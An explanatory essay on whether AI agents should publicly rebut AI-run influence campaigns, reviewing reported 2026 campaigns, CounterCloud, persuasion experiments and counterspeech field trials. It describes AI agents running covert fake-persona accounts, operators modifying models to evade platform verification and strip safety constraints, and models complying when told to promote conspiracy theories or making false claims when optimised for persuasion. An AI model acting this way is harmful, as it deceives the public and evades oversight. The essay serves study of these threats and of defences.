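# Should AI Agents Be Allowed to Argue Back Against Other AI Agents in Public Discourse?

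## What does it mean for an AI agent to argue back, and against what?

An influence campaign is an organised effort to shift public opinion or attention, often while hiding who is behind it. For most of their history, these campaigns needed people to write posts and run fake accounts. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to write and answer in ordinary language, now do some of the writing. More recently, campaigns have begun to use AI agents, programs built on a language model that take actions, such as posting or replying, with little human direction. Such an agent could also answer a campaign in public by rebutting its claims or crowding them out. Whether anyone should deploy one depends a good deal on how it works and what it would be answering.

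In an invented example, an AI agent runs an X account as a woman who doesn't exist, with a photograph and two years of posts about her garden. One evening it posts a claim that the county has thrown away 4,000 postal ballots. Within a minute, a second AI agent replies that the county has rejected 212 ballots, all for missing signatures, and links to the election office's daily count. The reply is for the bystanders, the few hundred people who read both posts without taking part in the exchange.

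The reply in this example is a rebuttal, a message that answers a specific claim with evidence or argument. Its operator could instead have tried dilution, which means posting enough other material that a campaign's messages make up a smaller share of what people see, for example by posting a few hundred explanations of how to track a postal ballot. Dilution doesn't require the operator to establish what happened to the 4,000 ballots, but it gives readers who have already seen the claim no reason to doubt it. Both are forms of counter-messaging, which is any public messaging meant to reduce the effect of an influence campaign. Counterspeech, a broader term from debates about free expression, means responding to harmful or false speech with more speech instead of removing it.

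The gardener may also be part of a swarm, a set of many AI-run accounts that keep separate identities, coordinate toward one goal and adapt to responses. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) further requires that a malicious swarm operate with minimal human oversight and be able to work across several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts repeated the same text on a fixed schedule, which made them fairly easy to spot. Members of a swarm vary their tone and wording, so a rebuttal under one post leaves the same claim unanswered in fifty others that word it differently.

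### The campaigns of 2026

In September 2026 The New York Times published an investigation of campaigns that AI agents had largely run by themselves. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), US intelligence agencies and security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private firms in Israel. People at these organisations chose Chinese models that anyone can download and modified them so that the agents could evade platforms' user verification. Hundreds of agents then opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted false information about politics and current events. US officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating the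 message.

In one Israeli case, IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group, ran roughly 1,000 fake accounts before the Israeli elections. Its agents, built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, denied that this was an influence campaign and called it defensive research into how people might misuse poorly safeguarded models. Sellek said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 of them worked, and that the agents' comments, meant to boost engagement, were not very successful. Having denied running an influence campaign, Sellek has an obvious reason to play down the results. Still, the figures suggest that the automation is less complete and reliable than the officials' description implies, since people bought the accounts and most of them didn't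 work.

Some campaigns are smaller. In August 2026, Meta disclosed an Iranian operation that used dozens of fake accounts to pose as American citizens on Facebook and Instagram and used AI to produce political content and memes, according to the Greek news site Skai.gr (*Meta*, 2026).

The two operations that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 relied much more on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". Dark Clark was a Russian effort in Latin America, aimed mainly at Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators appear to have used a fictitious "Mia Clark" to control a body called the Social Research Center, which recruited local staff. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees seem to have done their research in good faith, unaware that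 they were working for Russians, and that they wrote much of what the center published. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and script audio recordings, but they used it mostly for office work. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, describes operatives who relied on the chatbot to update their bosses. China-linked operators were already doing the same by the summer of 2025, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025).

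In one of those updates, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education directorate and telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the controversial nationalist Stepan Bandera. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. But OpenAI also found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned against taking their claims of impact at face value.

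Bogus Bylines was an Iranian operation built around seven invented journalists. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) recounts how one of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", placed a column in a small Florida newspaper warning Americans about the consequences of the war with Iran. Between July 2025 and October 2026, roughly a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 articles under the seven names. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft the pitch emails. Human editors decided whether to publish the articles, except in places such as the community section of Daily Kos, where posts go up without staff review. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

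OpenAI graded the operations on the IO Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign's material spreads beyond where it started. It gave the Russian operation a 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. It gave the Iranian articles a 4 and the Iranian comments a 2. A high grade means that journalists or politicians picked up the material, but it doesn't show whether anyone believed it.

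There is little evidence about whether such campaigns change what people believe. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran by hand. Just 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which those measures would miss, and that AI removes some of the limits on cost and pace that human operators faced. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of such campaigns but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik has come closest to measuring a fully autonomous operation, using a simulated platform. A manager agent revised its guidance as conditions changed,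 and operator agents chose their own actions. All three attitudes that the campaign targeted, including trust in democratic institutions, moved in the intended direction compared with runs without the campaign. This is good evidence that agents can run an entire operation themselves, but because the platform was simulated, it is weak evidence about how a real public would respond.

This record is a poor match for the picture of one bot answering another. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and found that those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. An agent that replies in comment threads would mostly meet campaigns where they are weakest. In the Social Research Center case, it would also have been arguing with real researchers who meant what they wrote. Dismissing them as bots would have been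 false, a mistake the agent could have avoided by addressing only the claim.

Defenders also cannot count on someone else to shut the campaigns down. OpenAI was able to ban the accounts behind both of its cases because the operators were using its own service. A ban does not stop anyone from using an open-weight model, which can be downloaded, modified and run outside the developer's control. The Russian network CopyCop runs uncensored models based on Meta's Llama 3 on its own machines and has used them to fill more than 300 fake news sites, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025). *Beyond Spam Bots*, from the NATO-accredited StratCom COE in Riga, reports that attempts to strip the safety constraints from open-source models succeeded 80 percent of the time. Such campaigns are likely to continue, which is much of the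 reason people consider answering them.

### Early attempts to automate the answer

Automated counter-argument is older than the agent-run campaigns that The New York Times described in 2026. In 2023 a developer using the name Nea Paw built CounterCloud, a system that looked for articles and posts critical of the United States and wrote replies to them. The Debrief's *Inside CounterCloud* first reported on the system, and WIRED followed with a report that other sites reprinted as *Researcher builds anti-Russia AI disinformation machine for $400*.

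CounterCloud continually collected material from a fixed list of sources, including the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik and the American site The Daily Beast, according to the consultancy PGI. A "gatekeeper" module then decided which items to target, according to the programme of the security conference Hackfest (2023). For each target, a language model wrote an opposing article, and the system credited it to an invented journalist and added comments from invented readers. IT World Canada also mentions audio clips of simulated newsreaders reading the articles. When Sputnik or the Russian embassy criticised the United States in a tweet, CounterCloud produced a curt rebuttal, sometimes with a link to a supporting article.

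CounterCloud took two engineers two months and cost $400 a month. Boucher, in *In The Debrief on AI-Powered Disinformation & CounterCloud*, called it apparently the first proof that someone had automated political argument of this kind at scale and with relative ease. Paw showed the output to WIRED but never posted it publicly, so CounterCloud provides no evidence about whether such replies influence readers.

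Paw intended the project as a warning about mass-produced disinformation, and the details support that warning. CounterCloud answered real state propaganda, but it did so in the voices of people who did not exist, and its rebuttals could link to articles it had written itself. PGI describes CounterCloud as pro-Biden and anti-Trump as well as anti-Russian, which helps explain why an American news site was on the same list as RT. By the definitions given earlier, the project was both counter-messaging and an influence campaign.

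The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, had ChatGPT rebut an NBC News article that questioned whether Ukraine could retake its territory, as a sketch of what an automated foreign ministry might do. Its follow-up, *More Experiments In Automated Diplomacy*, extended the test to four more articles. The prompt asked GPT-3.5 whether a text portrayed Ukraine negatively, including by suggesting that it might not win the war. If the text did not, the model was to answer "NO" and stop. Otherwise, it was to write a point-by-point rebuttal that portrayed Ukraine as strong and certain to win, in informal English suited to a Facebook post.

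The results were mixed. The model correctly answered "NO" three times in a row to a favourable piece from Foreign Policy. It responded to a Washington Post opinion piece and a Quincy Institute think-tank paper with cheerful posts full of flags and emoji, and with replies like "Defeat? No way!" In the project's own assessment, the texts were unimaginative, unpersuasive and built to a template. The model did not classify a BBC report of dozens wounded by Russian missiles in Kyiv as negative, although a human analyst would have seen a heavy bombardment as bad news for Ukraine. It then wrote an encouraging post, contrary to its instructions.

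GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current models write far better. The prompt is a more lasting problem, because it had the model check whether an article was unfavourable but not whether it was false. All of the articles came from ordinary news organisations or a think tank, and none were part of an influence campaign. With the same prompt, a better model would produce more convincing attacks on legitimate journalism.

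### Five choices and four types

A deployer, the person or organization that puts a model to use for a particular purpose, can always call that purpose defensive, as IntelEye did for a fleet of fake accounts. It is therefore more useful to sort these systems by five choices that every deployer has to make than by their stated aims.

Agents that argue back differ in who runs them. A ministry, a social media platform, a political party and a fact-checking charity could all publish the same correction, but they have different powers and answer to different people. Agents also differ in what triggers a reply, which could be a reader's question, a post that users have flagged, a finding that a claim is false or, as in GDELT's prompt, a finding that it is unwelcome. Deployers also choose whom the agent addresses. Arguing with an account run by another program makes sense only as a way to reach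 bystanders, whereas a human poster might reconsider or feel attacked.

Agents also differ in disclosure, which means telling readers that a message comes from an AI, who runs it, and whether it is part of a coordinated effort. An account may disclose only some of these facts, for example by admitting that it is a bot but hiding who pays for it. Finally, a person may or may not approve each message before it goes out. Approval slows replies, which matters against a campaign that posts around the clock, but a reviewer would probably have stopped GDELT's upbeat post about the missile strikes.

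The combinations are many in theory. Four of them cover most of what people have built or proposed.

| | Labelled correction | Reply on request | Unsolicited reply bot | Covert fleet of personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually runs it | A platform, or contributors under its rules | A platform or an AI company | Anyone with accounts and a model | A state, a party or a hired firm |
| Trigger | A post that may mislead | A user's question | Software that detects a claim | The operator's chosen topics or sources |
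| Whom it addresses | Everyone who sees the post | The person who asked, and bystanders | The poster and bystanders | Bystanders |
| Disclosure | Marked as a correction | An openly automated account | Anything from full to none | None, with false identities |
| Does a person approve each message? | Often, through review or ratings | No | Sometimes | Rarely |

A labelled correction appears beside or beneath the post it concerns, as in Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate short corrections. A reply on request comes from a chatbot that a reader has tagged in a thread to ask whether something is true. The agent that answered the false gardener is an unsolicited reply bot, because nobody in the thread had asked for it. The "defensive agents" that Schroeder and colleagues discuss would also post uninvited, but every message would have to carry a watermark and a clear label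 naming its source. CounterCloud was designed as a covert fleet, and IntelEye's accounts operated as one, whatever the company's purpose.

The type depends on the deployment as a whole and cannot be determined from the text alone. A foreign ministry that posted GDELT's rebuttals from its official page would be running an unsolicited reply bot, but if it posted the same sentences through a hundred fake citizen accounts, it would be running a covert fleet.

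## Can arguments written by AI change people's minds?

Arguments written by AI can change people's minds, at least when people have agreed to read them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which one person has a private text conversation with a chatbot. This is closest to a reply on request among the four types of deployment. A smaller group of experiments tests a single written message, which is more like a labelled correction or an unsolicited reply. Far fewer experiments have taken place on live platforms.

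In nearly all of these experiments, participants first rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a treatment group, which talks to a chatbot that argues for the statement, or a control group, which usually chats about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average except for the conversation. If the treatment group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. Everyone may have moved by 8 points, or one person in ten may have moved by 80, so the effect is not the percentage of people who changed their minds.

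### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had strong incentives to succeed. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions, typically for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a human or a machine. The researchers instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information. They offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

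| Persuader | Preparation | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Three weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research and a say in the topics | 8.3 |
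| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions only | About 13 |

During coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

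The AI tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human speed and length. Without those limits, it had produced 294 words in under a second, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words. With the limits, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely tracked the size of the effect.

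This matters for an agent that replies in public, because a reply under a post is usually short and its readers haven't agreed to a 14-minute discussion. The restricted AI is therefore the better guide to what such an agent could do, although even it had several turns to respond to objections. Its result suggests that an agent that can write thousands of short replies a day might argue about as well as a champion debater.

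The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and gave participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. People may be more willing to give away a bonus than their own savings, but this is at least evidence that the AI can affect more than survey answers.

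When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, most of the AI's effect on attitudes had worn off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new decision about donating. A single good conversation has only a small lasting effect, so a defender facing a campaign that repeats its claims every week would probably have to repeat the answers too.

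### More facts, less accuracy

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*), had already suggested that AI persuades mainly by providing information. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and collected nearly 77,000 responses from British adults. It compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective was an instruction to provide facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive.

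Extra training also made chatbots more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict which of a dozen draft replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The operators of an influence campaign could do the same without a big budget or any AI company's permission.

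The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, about 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 percent when it was told to focus on information and 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, with almost 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

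Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in election experiments that Nature published at the same time. More than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and was told to stick to the facts. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. When the researchers stopped a chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, and that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country, despite being told to be truthful.

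David Rand, a senior author on both papers, suspects that a model pushed to make more claims eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing others. One test in the Science paper fits this explanation. When researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. This suggests that the falsehoods result from the model being pushed for more claims and don't add to its persuasiveness.

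An influence campaign can tolerate false claims, but they defeat the purpose of a system meant to correct errors, and that system's readers are unlikely to notice them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied. A deployer that trains a correcting agent to be as persuasive as possible will therefore tend to get one that makes more claims and checks them less, with little complaint from readers. The deployer would do better to set a standard of accuracy first and accept whatever persuasiveness the agent can achieve within it.

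### Can AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories?

Influence campaigns often spread specific false stories, and the closest experiments on whether AI can talk people out of believing them are about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it with evidence that addressed their reasons. Belief fell by about 20 percent of its starting level. The effect was still there two months later, and it appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

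Science later attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data covering 2,044 believers, which give the same main results, including the effect at two months. The original team did the reanalysis, but anyone can now check it against the data.

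Most of the theories in that study were old, and a model can draw on decades of debunking when it argues about the moon landing. Campaigns also exploit breaking news, where a model has much less to draw on. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each time, a conversation with the AI reduced participants' belief in their own theories by about 7 points. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging people to wait until evidence was available.

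A third group in each experiment read a list of the known facts without discussing them. The AI conversation beat an unrelated chat by about 7 points and the list by about 6, so the list had an effect of roughly 1 point. This suggests that posting the same fact sheet under a thousand false claims may do little. A good rebuttal should do better because it answers a specific claim, but it would still lack the back-and-forth of a conversation.

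The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, a second gunman was caught near Trump. People who had talked to the AI were less likely than the others to think the truth about this new incident would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a later attack on a church in Michigan and found no such difference.

### Does truth give the defender an advantage?

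In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can talk people into a conspiracy theory as easily as out of one. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told an AI to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

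In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief in the theory by 12.1 points when it argued against it and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The difference in size was small enough to be chance. The standard version, with safeguards, gave almost the same result. These results show no advantage, in the average effect on belief, for the AI arguing the true side. Participants also thought the AI that promoted the theory argued better and was less adversarial than the one that argued against it.

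When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, its arguments against conspiracy theories were about as effective as before, at 11 points, but the effect of its arguments in favour dropped to 4.6. In some conversations the model set out to promote a theory, began listing true facts and ended up arguing against it. A correcting agent can therefore stick to accurate information and lose little or no persuasive power. Even with the instruction, though, about 4 percent of the debunking model's checkable claims were false. At that rate, an agent that posted 10,000 corrections with one checkable claim in each would publish about 400 new falsehoods.

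The operator of a hostile campaign won't instruct a model to be truthful, but the model's developer could build that instruction in. GPT-5.2 behaved as though OpenAI had done so. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and participants' belief in it fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88 to 97 percent of conversations. All four models have since been replaced, and a campaign can avoid such safeguards by using an open-weight model, as CopyCop does.

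A ban on false statements also doesn't stop a campaign from misleading people. The truthful model still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The false gardener could drop the claim about 4,000 ballots and instead post that the county had rejected 212, without mentioning the missing signatures. That post would be accurate, so an agent that checked it one statement at a time would find nothing to correct.

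The defender had its clearest advantage in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After the AI argued for a theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by less than 9 points with any of the models. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they privately suspect. The result is discouraging for campaigns that depend on real users to spread their stories, though these were mock posts and show only intentions.

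Corrections also worked well after people had been misled. When an AI told participants in a second conversation that the first had misled them and went through its false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The conditions were ideal, because the correction came within minutes, in full, and with an admission that the earlier source had lied. People who read a campaign's posts on their phones will rarely get a correction with any of these advantages.

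### Results that seem to disagree

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans. The average gap was a negligible 0.02 standard deviations. This is compatible with an AI beating champion debaters, because the two results are about different things. The meta-analysis compared AI with people, so a difference near zero means that the AI was about as persuasive as the humans, who may have been quite persuasive themselves.

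It also covered an earlier period, with a search for studies that ended in May 2025 and models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single message, which gives an AI little chance to use its main advantage, the amount of information it can provide over a conversation. The later tie between coached debaters and an AI limited to short, slow messages is consistent with this. Results varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use.

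In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 try to change Americans' views on immigration and on what teachers may say about politics in class. Some participants read one generic message, some read one message tailored to them, and others had a six-turn conversation. All the approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message.

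The studies agree on tailoring. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that personal information added less than half a point on average, which is too small for the experiments by Argyle and colleagues to have detected, since they could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. The studies do conflict on conversation, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found to be 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message. The most likely explanation is again the amount of information. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were much the same in every condition, and in one of their two kinds of conversation the AI mostly asked questions and offered no new arguments. A conversation that adds nothing new may have little advantage over a message.

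This is fairly encouraging for a defender. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also found that just reading LLM-written messages changed people's attitudes, including on divisive policies such as an assault weapons ban. A public reply can have some effect even if it doesn't draw readers into a conversation or use any information about them.

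### Do these trials measure the right thing?

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that trials recording attitudes just before and just after a conversation are too narrow, because they treat persuasion like a dose given to a patient. How people interpret a message also depends on who they think is speaking, whose interests they think it serves and how they believe the technology works, and most trials measure none of this. Each conversation also goes differently, so it is unclear what treatment the participants received.

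Wardle and colleagues draw their evidence from the transcripts of the 2024 conspiracy study. Some participants who were not persuaded dismissed the chatbot as naive, or as a machine that believed whatever officials told it. Others were angry, and one wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations could strengthen the most committed believers' views, and that someone who decides that all chatbots are politically biased may bring that view to later conversations with them.

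Some of these objections can be answered. A randomised trial can show that people respond without explaining why, and its average includes the angry participants. Several studies also followed up at one month, two months or up to ten months, and one measured donations. The transcripts show that some people were annoyed, but not that they believed the theory more firmly afterwards. Researchers could test this by checking whether belief rises more often among people who argued with the AI than among those who chatted about something else.

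The point about who seems to be speaking has more support, though the evidence is mixed. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the AI's arguments still worked when participants thought they came from a human, which suggests that content matters more than source. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that an AI correcting misconceptions about economics was less effective when people saw it as partisan. An agent run by a government or a political party could face that problem regularly.

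Follow-up surveys also can't change the fact that the participants in these trials were paid and had agreed to take part. Someone who gets an unrequested correction from a bot in front of their friends hasn't agreed to it, and may well react like the angry minority in the transcripts. But an agent that argues in public is mainly trying to reach bystanders, and the trials and transcripts offer little evidence about them because those conversations were private.

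### An illustrative calculation

These experiments measured effects on people who read what the AI wrote, but most people who see a false post will never read the reply. The following calculation shows how much that matters, using effect sizes from the experiments and invented figures for audience and readership.

Suppose a million people see the false post about the postal ballots and 2 percent of them, or 20,000, read the AI's reply. The average change across the audience is the average effect on readers of the reply multiplied by 0.02.

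| If the reply works as well as | Effect on each reader | Average effect on the whole audience |
|---|---|---|
| A long conversation with an unrestricted AI | 13 points | 0.26 points |
| A 200-word persuasive message | 7 points | 0.14 points |
| A list of facts | 1 point | 0.02 points |

The middle row is probably the most generous assumption a defender should make about a public reply. If about 40 percent of the effect remained after a month, as it did after conversations with GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, the average effect would fall from 0.14 points to about 0.06, which is too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

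The calculation doesn't account for how a reply could also help the defender by reducing the number of people who see the false post. The experiment with mock posts suggests that some people who read the reply would decide not to share the false post.

A defender would do more good by getting more people to read the reply than by making it more persuasive. Making it twice as persuasive would raise the average effect from 0.14 points to 0.28, while getting 20 percent of the audience to read the same reply, instead of 2 percent, would raise the effect to 1.4 points.

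## Do AI replies work in real online threads?

In the few experiments run on live platforms, AI replies have had small effects at best, and in one they may have made some posters behave worse. Most of these experiments dealt with hate speech or personal attacks, not the false claims that influence campaigns spread. The evidence on false claims comes mainly from Grok, the chatbot that X users can tag to ask whether a post is true. Grok answers quickly and often, but its typical answer gets few views.

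Unlike the participants in the persuasion experiments, someone who posts on X hasn't agreed to talk with a bot, may be hostile, and can ignore or block it at once. The account may also be run by another bot, which has no beliefs to change.

A reply can affect the poster's behaviour, for example by leading them to delete the post or write fewer like it. It can also affect what bystanders believe, or how far the original post spreads. These outcomes don't always go together, since a reply that infuriates the poster may still convince other readers. The main field experiments have each measured only one of these outcomes.

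### Replies to people who post abuse

In an early test, Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues ran a bot that used no language model on two Reddit forums for about six months (*Artificial intelligence against hate*, 2021). When software detected a personal attack, the bot replied three to six minutes later with a message assembled from prewritten parts. The messages expressed disapproval, appealed to general standards of conduct, or asked the attacker to remember that there were people on the other side of the screen. The account posed as an ordinary male user, which raises a separate ethical problem.

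The researchers compared 454 users who got a reply with 437 users of other forums who didn't. They measured the share of each person's comments that were personal attacks in the 60 days before and after. The share fell from 2.3 to 1.7 percent after messages of disapproval, from 2.1 to 1.4 percent after appeals to standards, and from 2.5 to 2.0 percent after appeals to empathy. It barely changed in the comparison group, from 1.9 to 2.0 percent. The replies seem to have prevented about six attacks in every 1,000 comments.

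That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers didn't assign users to the two groups at random. The bot always replied just after someone had lost their temper, but for the comparison users, the researchers chose a random moment to separate "before" from "after". People who have just behaved unusually badly tend to behave better later whether or not anyone replies to them. The researchers also left out anyone who commented less after the reply than before it, so they couldn't detect users the bot had driven away.

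Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, ran a randomized experiment on 2,664 X users who had posted hate speech in June and July 2024. Some users got a stock reply, some got a reply that Meta's open-weight LLM Llama 3 had tailored to their post, and a control group got no reply. Both kinds of reply came in two versions, one appealing to empathy and the other warning of consequences such as damage to the poster's reputation. The researchers followed all the users for two weeks and used software to score how toxic (rude or hostile) their posts were.

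| Reply | Users who deleted the hateful post | Hateful posts per user in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Stock appeal to empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Stock warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored appeal to empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

The stock warning was the only reply that significantly reduced hateful posting, by about one post per user. The tailored warning did no better than not replying, and after adjusting for differences between users, it led to 0.84 more hateful posts than the stock warning. People who got a tailored appeal to empathy were about 3 percentage points less likely to delete their post than people who got no reply.

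The "may" in the paper's title is justified. Bär and colleagues made 18 main comparisons, so they could expect about one to look significant by chance. Four were significant, but all four only just passed the usual threshold. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that tailoring helps, but weaker evidence that it does harm. Bär and colleagues suggest that people may recognise tailored text as machine-written and feel deceived, especially since the replies came from accounts that looked like ordinary users, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, better writing from newer models might not solve the problem.

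*Taming Toxic Talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested longer exchanges rather than single replies. The researchers worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities to invite people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot. The experiment had 893 participants. Many of those who talked to the chatbot did so in good faith, and some expressed remorse or a wish to change, but over the following month their behaviour didn't differ significantly from that of a control group. The researchers recruited the participants between August 2023 and April 2024, so a current model might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a chatbot by what people tell it during the conversation.

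### Replies meant for other readers

*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues, 2023) tested whether replying to a hateful post makes other people less likely to endorse it. For about four weeks in August and September 2023, the team's software searched Polish-language posts on Twitter (now X) for hate speech against Ukrainian refugees. GPT-4 then wrote replies of up to 200 characters, using 23 articles that the team had checked. The team randomly chose which tweets got a reply, posting 753 replies and leaving 729 similar tweets unanswered.

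The researchers measured how many likes each tweet gained per additional view. Among original tweets that gained at least 10 more views, the unanswered ones got about 35 likes per 1,000 views and the answered ones about 27, a reduction of 23 percent. Among original tweets with at least 100 more views, the reduction was only 8 percent and could easily have been due to chance. The replies had no reliable effect when the hateful tweet was itself a reply, perhaps because fewer people read that far down a thread.

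One significant result in four comparisons is modest support for the idea, and the effect was weakest on tweets with larger audiences, where it would have mattered more. Likes are also an imperfect measure of belief, since some readers may have agreed with the hateful tweet but not wanted to be seen liking it when a rebuttal appeared below.

The system in the experiment also relied on human reviewers, who rejected 406 of the 1,282 replies that GPT-4 drafted, or almost a third. In 238 of those cases, the software had mistaken a tweet for hate speech. Other drafts were off-topic, controversial or of poor quality, or contained invented facts. An unsolicited reply bot without reviewers would have posted all 406 drafts.

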